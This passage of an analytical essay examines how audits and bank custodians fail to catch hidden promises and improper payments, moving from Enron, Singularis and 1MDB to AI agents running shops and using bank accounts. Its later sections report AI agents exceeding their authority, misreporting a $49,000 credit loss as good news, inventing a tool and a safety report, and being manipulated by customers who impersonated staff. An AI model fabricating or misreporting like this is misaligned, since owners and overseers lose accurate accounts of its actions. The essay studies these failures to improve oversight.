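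If Enron's auditor had written to Merrill in January 2000 to ask whether Enron had agreed to buy back the barges, Merrill might have been able to answer "no" without quite lying, even if the SEC's account is right. Enron could keep its promise by finding another buyer, as happened when LJM2 bought the interest. The auditor would have done better to ask whether anyone connected with Enron had given any assurance, written or oral, about a resale, a profit or protection from losses. That question would also have brought up a promise merely to look for a buyer, and the auditor could have decided how to account for it.

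The letter also has to reach somebody who was on the call. Merrill's accounts department could have replied in good faith that it knew of nothing beyond the contract. When there is a risk of fraud, the standards suggest addressing the request to a particular person, which here would have meant the bankers who negotiated the deal.

Those bankers would also have had the most reason to lie. A bank normally gains little by misreporting a client's balance, but a company that has received a secret promise may benefit from hiding it. If Merrill had disclosed a guarantee, Enron would have lost the profit it wanted to report, and Merrill might have lost Enron's future business. Under the confirmation standard, auditors should consider such incentives when they choose whom to ask.

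A signed denial can still help, for much the same reason as Alice's signature. If Merrill had stated in writing that it had no assurance from Enron, and Enron had then refused to help it sell, Merrill would have had to explain its own letter in court. That risk should deter anyone who might need a court to enforce such a promise from signing a false denial. It deters companies much less when they expect to do business together for years, because each can rely on the other wanting the next deal. In Enron's case, a false letter would at least have given investigators firmer evidence than conflicting memories of a phone call.

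Confirmation between FTX and Alameda would have been almost useless. Ellison had publicly said that Alameda was treated the same as other market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell on an exchange. She would presumably have told an auditor the same thing, and Bankman-Fried controlled both the company requesting the confirmation and the one giving it. When the counterparty is an affiliate, a checker needs to examine the ledger and the code directly.

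Auditors can also look at what happens after a deal, because a sale looks much more like a loan if the buyer resells a few months later at cost plus a steady return. LJM2 bought Merrill's interest in the barges, so the payment to Merrill would not necessarily have appeared on Enron's bank statements. The auditor would have had to ask Merrill whether it still owned the barges and, if not, who had bought them and for how much.

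AI agents that negotiate by text may make this kind of promise easier to find, because a message leaves a record that a phone call often does not. An auditor could search the messages for words like "buy back" or ask another model to look for less obvious assurances. This works only if the organization cannot edit or delete the messages and its agents have no other way to talk to the counterparty.

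## Singularis, 1MDB and whether a custodian must ask what a payment is for

In the cases so far, a custodian's statement was misleading mainly because of what it left out. But even a complete record can include authorized spending that does not serve the principals. A custodian could catch such spending only by asking what the money was for, and English courts have decided that a bank must sometimes ask.

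### Eight payments on the owner's orders

Singularis Holdings was a Cayman Islands company that managed the personal assets of Maan Al Sanea, the owner of the Saad Group in Saudi Arabia. He was its only shareholder, its chairman, president and treasurer, and the only person who could sign for its bank accounts. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019), the company's six other directors had no influence over how he ran it.

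In 2007 Daiwa, an investment bank and broker, lent Singularis money to buy shares and took the shares as security. After the shares were sold in June 2009 and the proceeds repaid the loan, Daiwa held 204 million dollars in cash for Singularis. The money was in a segregated client account, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd*, so Daiwa kept it apart from its own funds, much as a custodian would.

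In June and July Al Sanea ordered eight payments, each between 1 million and 180 million dollars. About 199 million went to a hospital company he owned and the other 5 million to an aviation company he chaired, according to Mondaq's *Take care with Quincecare*. Once the account was empty, he put Singularis into liquidation, and it could not pay its creditors.

Daiwa could have confirmed the balance accurately on any day that summer. The liquidators, who had to recover what they could for the creditors, sued Daiwa in 2014 for making the payments.

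### When a bank must hold off

They relied on the Quincecare duty, named after the 1992 case *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*. A bank must not carry out a customer's order if it knows the order is dishonest, deliberately ignores obvious dishonesty or recklessly fails to ask questions. In practice, it must hold off paying for as long as it has reasonable grounds to believe, even without proof, that someone is trying to misappropriate the company's money.

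A bank is judged by what an ordinary prudent banker would have thought. This protects banks quite well, because business depends on trust and a banker very rarely expects a director to defraud his own company. The judge who set out the duty found that the bank in that case had not breached it. A legal briefing, *Application of the Quincecare duty of care in Hong Kong*, describes the claim against Daiwa as the first to succeed.

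Daiwa had many reasons to ask what the payments were for. The press had widely reported a freeze on Al Sanea's assets in Saudi Arabia, and Daiwa had reacted by winding down its dealings with Singularis. Its senior managers knew about the serious financial trouble on the customer's side, according to Conventus Law (2019). The payments had no clear commercial purpose, according to South Square's *Banks’ liability for fraudulent withdrawals by authorised individuals*. Daiwa's head of compliance had warned staff to make sure any payment was properly authorized and "appropriate". Yet employees, including a senior compliance officer, approved the payments without enough inquiry, according to Schindlers' *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd*.

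The trial judge found that any reasonable banker would have noticed the "many obvious, even glaring, signs" of fraud, a phrase the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes from the appeal. The appeal judges agreed but called the case exceptional. Daiwa had acted on the bad news about Al Sanea to protect itself, so it could hardly claim that it was too vague to act on for its customer.

### Whose fraud it was

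Daiwa's best argument was that Al Sanea and Singularis were effectively the same. He owned all of the company and made all its decisions, so his fraud was the company's fraud, and a company should not be able to sue its bank for following its instructions.

The Supreme Court rejected this. A company is a separate legal person from its shareholders and directors, and whether a court treats a director's fraud as the company's own depends on why the question arises. The Quincecare duty exists to protect a company from the people it trusts to give payment instructions. If their fraud counted as the company's, the duty would not protect the company when it most needed protection. The court also thought that excusing Daiwa would weaken the public interest in having banks help to uncover financial crime.

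The trial judge still cut the damages by 25 percent because the company was partly at fault, through Al Sanea and the directors who had done nothing. That left Daiwa liable for about 153 million dollars before interest and costs.

Al Sanea, the company's only shareholder, wanted the payments and would have approved them if Daiwa had asked him. But the losses fell on creditors the company could no longer pay, so Daiwa needed to ask whether the payments served the company.

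### Mrs Philipp's own instructions

The Supreme Court limited the duty in 2023. A fraudster had persuaded Mr and Mrs Philipp to send 700,000 pounds to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), a police officer had visited them at home and warned them of the fraud, but Mrs Philipp still went to a Barclays branch and authorized payment.

Mrs Philipp's lawyers wanted the court to extend the Quincecare duty to customers who are themselves deceived, but the UK Supreme Court refused in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. It held that a bank has a strict duty to make a payment when a customer with enough money in the account authorizes it (quoted in DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court*, 2023). Mrs Philipp could continue with a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money. Brown, Shillito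 and McIlroy conclude in *Any protection against authorised push payment fraud?* that any wider protection is now up to Parliament and regulators.

The court explained the Quincecare duty as an ordinary application of the law of agency, according to Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment*. An agent has no authority to defraud the person he acts for. If a bank has reason to suspect that an agent is doing so, the agent's order may not be the customer's, and the bank should check before it pays. Mrs Philipp gave the order herself, so the bank had no agent's authority to doubt.

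This distinction would be hard to apply to an AI-run organization, because neither judgment deals with software that orders payments. A court might treat a purchasing program like an employee whose authority has limits. Or it might treat the program as a tool through which the company gives its own orders, in which case the bank's strict duty to pay would seem to apply.

The duty also concerns dishonesty. A program that spends $50,000 on useless stock because it misread a sales figure is not committing fraud. Even if a court treated the program as an agent, a bank would probably have no reason to refuse the payment. English law therefore requires custodians to stop some thefts, but not to judge whether customers spend their money well.

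### Fund units at BSI

The asset at Daiwa was cash, so nobody could dispute its value. The Malaysian state fund 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) held an asset that was much harder to value. According to the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2017), a 1MDB subsidiary held fund units at BSI Bank in Singapore, and BSI's statement valued them at 2.318 billion dollars. The complaint's claims are allegations in a civil case to seize assets, not findings.

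Malaysia's government owned 1MDB, which was supposed to invest for the country's benefit. The complaint alleges that between 2009 and 2011, 1MDB officials sent more than $1 billion to a Swiss account on the pretense of investing in a joint venture with PetroSaudi, a private oil company. The account belonged to Low Taek Jho, a businessman who had no formal position at 1MDB but had great influence over it.

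That left a hole in the investment. 1MDB hid it, according to the complaint, by exchanging the investment for other assets until outsiders could no longer easily see what it owned:

1. In June 2010 it exchanged its share of the joint venture for debt notes that the venture issued.
2. In June 2012 it exchanged the notes for 49 percent of a PetroSaudi subsidiary, along with an option to buy the rest. The subsidiary's main assets were two drilling ships with contracts in Venezuela.
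3. It then sold the 49 percent to an affiliate of an investment firm, Bridge Partners, for promissory notes, and used those notes to buy units in a Cayman Islands fund that Bridge Partners managed. The fund's only asset was the same 49 percent.

In September 2012 Brazen Sky, the 1MDB subsidiary that held the units, opened an account at BSI, which became the units' custodian. If an auditor had asked, BSI would have truthfully confirmed that the units existed, because it had both the account and the units. Wirecard's banks, by contrast, denied having any such account.

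### How the units came to be worth 2.318 billion dollars

The company that owned the drilling ships reported net assets of $93.6 million at the end of 2012 and an operating loss of $111.6 million for the year. A 49 percent share of those net assets is about $46 million, so the value on BSI's statement was roughly 50 times as high. Good drilling contracts could have given the company a market value above its net assets, but the Venezuelan state oil company was paying late and one contract had already expired.

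1MDB first suggested relying on an analysis by the financial firm Lazard, which had used aggressive assumptions supplied by 1MDB to reach a valuation of more than 2 billion dollars. BSI, Bridge Partners or both thought this was not good enough. A BSI banker warned against commissioning another valuation, because a report that was too far-fetched would "stick in the books forever".

Instead, they agreed to value the units at cost. 1MDB said it had given up $2.22 billion of value for its stake, and they added a premium of about $98 million. BSI put the total on a bank statement in November 2012. The figure had come from the customer, but a reader of the statement would have thought it was the bank's own.

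The auditor, KPMG, seems to have had some doubts. In December 2012 it met 1MDB officials and BSI bankers at the bank's offices. According to the complaint, the officials and bankers did not mention the ships and gave the impression that cash backed the units. Two weeks later KPMG signed the accounts, which included a note on the 2.318 billion invested in the fund. It resigned in early 2014 after complaining that it knew too little about the fund's assets and how they had been valued.

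The complaint alleges that staff at BSI, the custodian, were among those who misled KPMG, the auditor, so a direct answer from BSI would not have been enough. KPMG could have asked BSI for the source of the price as well as the number of units, and asked the fund's manager for a list of the fund's assets. Honest answers from both would have told KPMG about the ships, and false answers would have been harder to explain away later than a vague impression from a meeting.

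Redeeming some of the units for cash is ordinarily a good test of their value. In late 2014 1MDB said it had redeemed more than 1.2 billion dollars' worth. The complaint alleges that this money came from a Deutsche Bank loan to 1MDB and passed through the fund's and Brazen Sky's accounts several times. For example, 400 million dollars sent through the accounts three times would look like 1.2 billion dollars of redemptions. BSI could have confirmed each payment, but an auditor would have needed the history of both accounts and the loan to see that the fund had not earned the money.

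### What the Singapore regulator found

In May 2016 the Monetary Authority of Singapore moved to close BSI's business there. Its statement, reproduced by Mondo Visione as *MAS Directs BSI Bank To Shut Down In Singapore* (2016), did not mention 1MDB, but *BSI Singapore shutdown a wake-up call for private banks in Asia* (Jucca and Azhar, Reuters, 2016) linked the closure to the bank's dealings with the fund.

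The regulator had found serious weaknesses in how BSI checked the assets behind investment funds it arranged for customers. The bank had also processed unusual transactions, often without economic substance. It had approved them on the customer's word alone, although the documents were deficient and its own compliance officers had raised concerns. Some staff had misled auditors, helped with improper valuations and taken instructions from people not authorized to represent the customer. The regulator fined BSI 13.3 million Singapore dollars for 41 breaches of its rules against money laundering and referred six managers and staff to the public prosecutor.

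These findings are stronger evidence than the American complaint, because the bank's supervisor made them after three inspections. They closely match the complaint's allegations, but they do not establish what happened in Brazen Sky's account.

The finding about unauthorized instructions matters to anyone who relies on a custodian to obey only authorized people. The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) alleges that Low, who held no position at 1MDB, controlled the Brazen Sky account.

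1MDB and Brazen Sky are now suing BSI for 394 million dollars. In 2025 the High Court in Singapore rejected the bank's attempt to have the case thrown out, according to Malay Mail's *1MDB wins key ruling in Singapore as BSI Bank loses appeal* (2025). The court did not decide whether BSI was liable.

Compliance staff at both Daiwa and BSI saw reasons for concern before the damage was complete, but their colleagues went ahead anyway. BSI's bankers had discussed the plan with 1MDB, so the bank already knew what the fund units were for. Requiring it to ask more questions would not have helped much unless someone who distrusted the answers could also stop the transaction.

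### AI agents in customers' accounts

Daiwa and BSI at least knew the names of the people they dealt with. In October 2026 reports appeared that American banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts and could not always tell whose instructions the agents were following. An AI agent is a program that takes actions for a user, such as logging in to a website or paying a bill. Mills (2026) described two different problems in *Scoop*, written for the news site Axios.

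The first is that customers give their usernames and passwords to agents the banks have not approved. Most banks require customers to log in themselves. The banks' public statements at least indirectly support this part of the report. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their login details to anyone. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that letting in "just any outside agents" was too risky. Charles Schwab's chief executive had said his company was already blocking unauthorized agents, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

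The second problem is that some agents appear to do things their users never asked for. This claim comes from unnamed people at or close to the banks. The only detailed example is an agent that called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Mills told CBS that the agents were not hacking accounts or emptying them and were largely following their users' instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", though unnamed sources said that it had begun to block outside agents. Both statements could be true, since a bank can block agents that behave well.

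One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to distinguish one agent from another, or an agent with the customer's permission from one without it. If so, the banks cannot know how many agents have exceeded their instructions. An odd payment might come from a faulty agent or from a customer with an odd request. The evidence that agents use customers' logins is fairly good, but the evidence that they act on their own is weak, and none of these reports identifies a customer who lost money because an agent did so.

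The banks have mostly responded by restricting access. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America are limiting automated agents, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Mother Jones. Most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving towards it, which would let an agent view an account but not move money. Budgeting apps have had such access for years. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, supported this approach in a post on X. He argued that an agent using its owner's login is "in no way" a cyberattack, but thought permission to make payments was a different kind of risk.

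Some banks have also created approved ways for business customers to connect AI agents. Morgan Stanley is opening its stock-plan systems to agents built by corporate clients, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. The bank then at least knows that it is dealing with software and whose it is.

### What a valid login proves

A correct password shows that whoever is logging in has the password, but not whether that is the customer or a program, what the customer told the program to do, or what the payment is for.

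Suppose a company's purchasing program orders a $40,000 payment to a supplier. The owner may have asked for it, the program may have misread the stock records, or it may have followed instructions a stranger hid in an email. The bank sees the same login, payee and amount in each case, so it cannot tell which happened even if it checks those details perfectly.

Shared logins also hide whether an order came from the customer or an agent, and the Quincecare duty depends on that fact. The duty requires an English bank to be suspicious of an agent who seems to be cheating the customer, but an order the agent gives with the customer's own password looks like the customer's own. A court might later decide that it was not, but by then the money would probably be gone.

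Separate logins for agents would solve part of this problem. The customer could tell the bank that a program may pay five named suppliers up to $10,000 each per month and do nothing else. The bank could then reject the $40,000 payment without knowing why the program had ordered it. Such limits would also stop the agent in a hypothetical example from Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. A user asks the agent to buy something with a credit card that has no credit left, and the agent moves money from another of the user's accounts to complete the purchase.

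These limits let the bank check whether the agent is allowed to make a payment, but the owner still has to decide whether the payment is worth making. The agent could pay an approved supplier 9,000 dollars for goods that nobody wants without breaking any of the bank's rules.

### Whether custodians should question more payments

The best reason to make custodians ask what a payment is for is that they are often the last outsiders who can stop it. If Daiwa had refused in June 2009, the 204 million dollars would still have been there for Singularis's creditors. A court did order Daiwa to pay damages, but the litigation began five years after the payments and took another five years.

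Liability also gives banks a reason to take the task seriously, though an American bank may have less reason to worry about an agent that uses a customer's password. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* claims that customers who hand over their logins are very unlikely to get their money back, because the law would treat the payment as voluntary. That is the site's reading of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and a court might disagree.

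However, a bank that asks too many questions will delay a large number of good payments. Suppose it handles 1 million payments a month, of which 100 are fraudulent or contrary to the customer's wishes. Its software flags 90 percent of the bad payments and 1 percent of the good ones.

- bad payments flagged = 90 percent of 100 = 90
- good payments flagged = 1 percent of 999,900 = 9,999

The bank holds up about 111 good payments for every bad one it catches. If each query takes half an hour, the work would need more than 30 full-time staff. Some of the delayed payments would be wages or urgent bills. Paying late can cause the customer a loss, so the law also requires the bank to act promptly.

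The bank could instead question only payments that take most of an account's balance or go to a company connected with the person who ordered them. Suppose there are 2,000 of these a month and they include half of the bad ones. With the same error rates, the bank would catch 45 bad payments and delay about 20 good ones. It would miss more than half of the bad payments, but the queries would take only about 33 hours. Al Sanea's largest payment would have met both conditions, since it took $180 million of the $204 million and went to a company he owned. The bank would not have caught 1MDB's exchange of shares for fund units this way, because no cash left an account.

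The customer's loss of control is a more serious objection than cost, at least for honest organizations. A custodian that refuses payments it considers unwise has a veto over a business it does not own and may not understand. It might reject an unusual but sensible investment because it would face blame for a loss and get no share of the profit. Strict obedience to the customer's instructions can also be very expensive, as it was for the Philipps, but most people would probably not want their bank to decide what they may do with their own money.

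The person who ordered a payment is also a poor one to ask about its purpose. Al Sanea supplied false documents about his payments, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any payment within seconds, including one it has made by mistake.

The principals would do better to name in advance someone who does not order payments, and have the custodian ask that person about unusual ones. This is a confirmation in reverse, and it works only if that person is willing to say no. The six inactive directors of Singularis would probably have approved whatever Al Sanea wanted. American prosecutors allege that public officials took part in the 1MDB fraud, so asking the government might not have protected the public either.

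For an AI-run organization, it seems most sensible for the owners to give the custodian a short set of rules when they open the account. The rules could list approved payees, cap monthly spending and require a named person's consent for anything larger or for any exchange of assets without a market price. The custodian would then enforce the owners' decisions instead of making its own, and most payments could go through without delay. Only the owners should be able to change the rules, because otherwise the AI could raise its own spending limit.

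The monthly cap matters because software can split one purchase into many. With only a limit of 5,000 dollars per payment, a program could spend 1 million dollars in 200 payments. The cap would limit the loss, but the owners would still have to check the invoices and the goods to find out whether the money had bought anything useful.

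## AI-run shops and promises that never reached the bank account

Spending limits apply to payments, but an AI agent can also commit a business to something by sending a message, which no bank will see. The best evidence of how this happens comes from a few real shops that Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has run since 2025, at first with the AI developer Anthropic. Language models choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers. The sums have been small, and most of the trouble came from mistakes or eagerness to please, with little sign of concealment. Even so, a bank statement would not have shown several of the shops' promises or some of the payments that customers may have sent.

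### What the agents could do and what people approved

The first shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a self-checkout iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), a version of its Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran the shop for about a month. Claudius could research products, change prices, keep notes on its cash and chat on Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could not send real emails. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

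By August 2025 Andon had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. One was at Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reports more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. The agents made all the business decisions, but a person had to complete each purchase. Andon's staff paid refunds by hand and reviewed at least some emails before the agents could send them.

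These controls stopped some bad decisions. Customers who copied an Andon employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order. Another agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, on behalf of a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend. A human reviewer rejected the email.

The agents' chats with customers had no such barrier. Andon's staff read almost every conversation, but an agent could make a promise before anyone read it. Andon also had other language models check short stretches of messages for misbehavior, but those models often lacked the context to judge whether an agent was telling the truth.

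### Fifty thousand dollars of store credit

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, started a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. A customer Andon calls Mark saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A second customer, "Ben", then offered $1,000 for 1,000 of those credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben told it to do the math correctly, and it agreed that he should get $50,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also deducted $13 for his other orders, which left him with

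- 50,000 − 1,000 − 13 = $48,987 of credit

When someone later asked the agent whether Happy Hour made financial sense, it sent Andon an urgent alert. The alert reported an account balance of about $1,001, revenue of $40, and about $493,345 in cost of goods sold. It also called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection".

It is unclear whether Ben's $1,000 ever arrived. If he paid in cash, all but about $1 of the $1,001 came from him, which would fit the agent's warning that the shop risked bankruptcy without his investment. If he paid with credit, as the earlier conversation suggests, the $1,001 came from somewhere else or the agent had counted money it never received. Andon puts the direct loss at $49,000, which fits both cases, because the shop would lose that much whether it gave $50,000 of credit for $1,000 in cash or $49,000 of credit for nothing.

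A bank statement would show whether $1,000 was deposited and whether the account really held $1,001. But it would omit Ben's remaining credit and the orders that would cost the shop $493,345 to fill. On the agent's own figures, the shop had about 20 cents in the bank for every $100 of goods it had promised. A card issuer would also have had no record of these debts until somebody bought the goods. The chat contained the customers' names, the terms and Ben's running balance, so it was the best record of what the shop owed.

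Even with the chat, the debt to Ben is hard to value. If the shop normally charged twice what it paid for its stock, honoring $48,987 of credit would cost it about $24,500. Honoring the same credit at Happy Hour prices would cost far more. The agent had quoted another customer $1 for a Tesla Cybertruck. A court would probably not hold a shop to such an obvious joke, but a customer who had bought $50 of credit for $1 in good faith might have a better case.

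The agent later cancelled Happy Hour orders, though Andon does not report whether it also cancelled Ben's credit. Nobody would have bought the truck anyway, because a person had to approve the purchase. That approval step protected the shop's cash, but it came after the agent had made the promise.

The agent did not hide any of this from Andon. It volunteered the cost of the goods and asked for guidance. But it reported Ben's purchase of credit as good news and did not list the credit among the shop's debts. Although the agent was apparently trying to report the shop's troubles, an owner who relied on its alert would have missed a debt of almost $49,000.

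### Payments to an account that did not exist

Claudius had earlier made a different kind of mistake. It took payments through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic does not report whether anyone tried. If the account did not exist, the payment would have failed and the customer would probably have complained. If a stranger had an account with that name, the stranger would have received the money.

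Venmo could have accurately listed every payment that reached the shop's real account. It might also have recorded a payment to the stranger, but it would have had no reason to connect that payment with the shop. A card issuer would at most have recorded that a customer funded a Venmo payment. But the Slack messages would have shown that the customer was following Claudius's instructions.

Without the messages, a checker would have to compare sales with receipts. Suppose the checkout recorded 100 cans sold at $3 each, but the shop received only $240. The missing $60 could mean that customers paid the wrong account, took cans without paying or used discount codes. Claudius handed out many discount codes and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, so a checker could easily have blamed the shortfall on those discounts and giveaways.

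Anthropic later gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links, mainly so that it could collect money before ordering goods. The software also fills in the account on each link, so Claudius does not have to supply it. Claudius could still type a false account into a chat, so customers would have to know to pay only through the links.

An agent that wanted money its owners did not know about could divert payments in the same way. The owners' bank statement would look the same whether the agent had done it deliberately or by mistake.

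### An AI manager with the shopkeeper's faults

Anthropic published a second report, also titled *Project Vend*, in December 2025. It covers a longer phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Claudius still had no way to pay for anything, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which said all financial decisions needed its approval.

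Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but Seymour issued three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

These concessions would affect a bank statement differently:

- If the shop takes $10 off a price, the customer pays $10 less and the deposit is smaller.
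- If it refunds $10, the bank records a payment out.
- If it gives $10 of store credit, the bank records nothing. When the customer spends the credit, the shop loses goods and again receives no money.

A manager that replaced discounts with credit could therefore make this month's bank statement look better and later ones look worse. Nothing suggests that Seymour was trying to do this.

Anthropic thinks Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. This is some evidence, though from only one small business, that two copies of a model should not count as two people when an organization separates duties. The shop did become more profitable, and it mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic attributes much of this to procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers.

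Neither agent noticed a problem when an engineer proposed a contract for onions. The engineer wanted the shop to agree to buy a large amount in January at a price fixed now. Seymour drafted something slightly different, in which the employee would buy 400 pounds of onions directly and the two sides would settle the difference from 65 cents a pound. If the price rose to 80 cents, the shop would owe

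- 400 × $0.15 = $60

If the price of onions fell to 50 cents, the employee would owe the shop $60. In effect, the shop would be betting on a fall. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

If the two sides had signed, no money would have moved that day. The bank and the card issuer would have had no record of the contract, but the Slack messages already set out the quantity, the price and who would owe whom. In January the bank might have recorded a $60 payment without showing what it was for. Someone reading the messages would have found the contract but would have needed to know the law.

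After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius also offered that employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. If the employee had started work, the shop's bank records would not have shown the job until the first wage payment.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Here the bank records would have given some warning, because the shop paid for goods and received very little from customers. Theft or a lack of customers could produce the same pattern, so someone would still have had to read the messages to find out why.

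### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, and had a corporate credit card and a $100,000 budget. Its instructions were to spend less than that and make a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna called the shop Andon Market and filled it with books, candles, games and art prints. It hired painters through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*.

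Luna had much more power to spend than Claudius, but it is hard to tell how much still needed human approval. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that Luna had "full autonomy" except over the lease, which people had to sign. He told another outlet that Andon had also helped with legal matters such as permits. SFGate, a local news site, reported in September that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Luna chose the shop's two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

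The shop's largest known commitment is the lease that people signed. The rent is $7,500 a month for three years, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage, so the total is

- 36 × 7,500 = $270,000

That is almost three times Luna's budget. A bank statement would show each month's rent as it was paid, but not how many months remained.

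Luna has also made smaller commitments. Andon told Bloomberg that Luna had applied for credit. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, published 13 days into the experiment, Luna wrote that it had secured consignment deals with local artists. In a consignment deal, the artist leaves work with the shop, owns it until it sells, and then receives a share of the price. The table compares what each record would probably contain, assuming Luna paid for its supplies by card.

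| Event | Bank | Card issuer | Luna's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna applies for credit | Nothing until a lender pays out | Nothing, unless Luna applied to the card issuer | The application, if Luna sent it in writing, and what it told the lender |
| Luna takes an artist's work on consignment | The customer's payment when the work sells | Nothing about the deal | The artist's share of the price |
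| Luna orders 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then lists them for sale | The payment of the card bill | The seller and the amount | Perhaps why Luna ordered so many |
| An employee charges snacks to the store's card | The payment of the card bill | The seller and the amount | Only what somebody told Luna |

Suppose Luna sells a print for $60 and has promised the artist 60 percent. The bank records $60, but $36 of it is due to the artist. The unsold prints on the wall also look like the shop's stock, though they belong to someone else.

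SFGate mentions the snacks in its account of why Luna fired one of its workers in August. Andon Market sells snacks, so a card issuer could not easily tell an employee's lunch from new stock. To find out, the owners would have to compare the receipt with the shelves or ask the staff.

Some of Luna's statements could also have misled outsiders. It did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their boss. According to bzh.life, when one applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also said it could turn a profit in three months, which its founders thought unlikely. The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Even without lying, Luna might have misled a lender if it had put that forecast in a credit application. The bank's record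 of the loan would not show what Luna had said to get it.

### What the remaining $60,000 leaves out

By mid-September, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. On those figures, the shop was clearly failing as a business, and its full loss is probably larger than the $40,000 it had used.

Rent from April to August would come to $37,500, which leaves $2,500 for everything else, including stock, builders, wages and the model. Sales may have covered some of the difference, but they did not cover even the cost of the model, so Andon probably paid some bills from other accounts. A bank could confirm the $60,000 without showing how much the shop had cost its owners.

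It is also unclear whether the loss went against the owners' wishes. Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, had said from the start that they did not expect the shop to make much money. Barmann (2026), *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. If the founders mainly want research results and publicity, they might consider $40,000 well spent, although an owner who needed the shop's income would not.

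*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post by Andon about its café, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The bank or card issuer could have confirmed the payments, and the baristas could have confirmed that the food arrived, but neither confirmation would have shown the owners that the café couldn't use it. The shelf where the baristas put Mona's odd purchases, which they called the "Hall of Shame", was probably more useful to the owners than the bank statement.

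A card record can also show only one side of a trade. Andon's office agent, Bengt, traded Amazon purchases for data to train a face-recognition system, according to an interview with Andon's founders on Latent Space. The card issuer would have recorded the purchases but not the data Bengt received. If an agent can acquire something valuable this way, its owners need a record of what it holds as well as what it spends.

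### Asking the agent what it has promised

An owner who asks the agent for a list of its promises may get an incomplete or false one, because agents sometimes forget things and sometimes make them up. Before Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. An agent could forget a promise to a customer in the same way.

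Invented answers are a bigger problem. In one of Andon Labs' vending businesses, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart and left a person to place the order. Backlund doubted this and asked for details. The agent gave him the tool's name and a list of its inputs, though no such tool existed. When he threatened to shut the agent down, it offered to stop using the tool but did not admit that it had made the tool up.

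Another agent, which ran on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b model, was asked for a monthly safety inspection report that did not exist. It invented an inspection date and findings, supplied a link and claimed to have emailed a copy. Andon found that when its agents deceived people, they nearly always did so by inventing something to please them. An agent asked for a complete list of debts could easily produce one that looked complete but had little evidence to support it.

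These examples date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Even so, an agent's own list should count for no more than a manager's written assurance does in an audit.

Customers are a better source. Unlike the recipient of a secret promise, a customer with store credit usually wants it counted. The checker could ask each customer what the shop owes them, leaving the amount blank. Ben would probably have reported his $48,987 willingly. Other customers might exaggerate, so the checker would have to compare their answers with the messages. This would be practical for a few hundred customers, though some would not reply.

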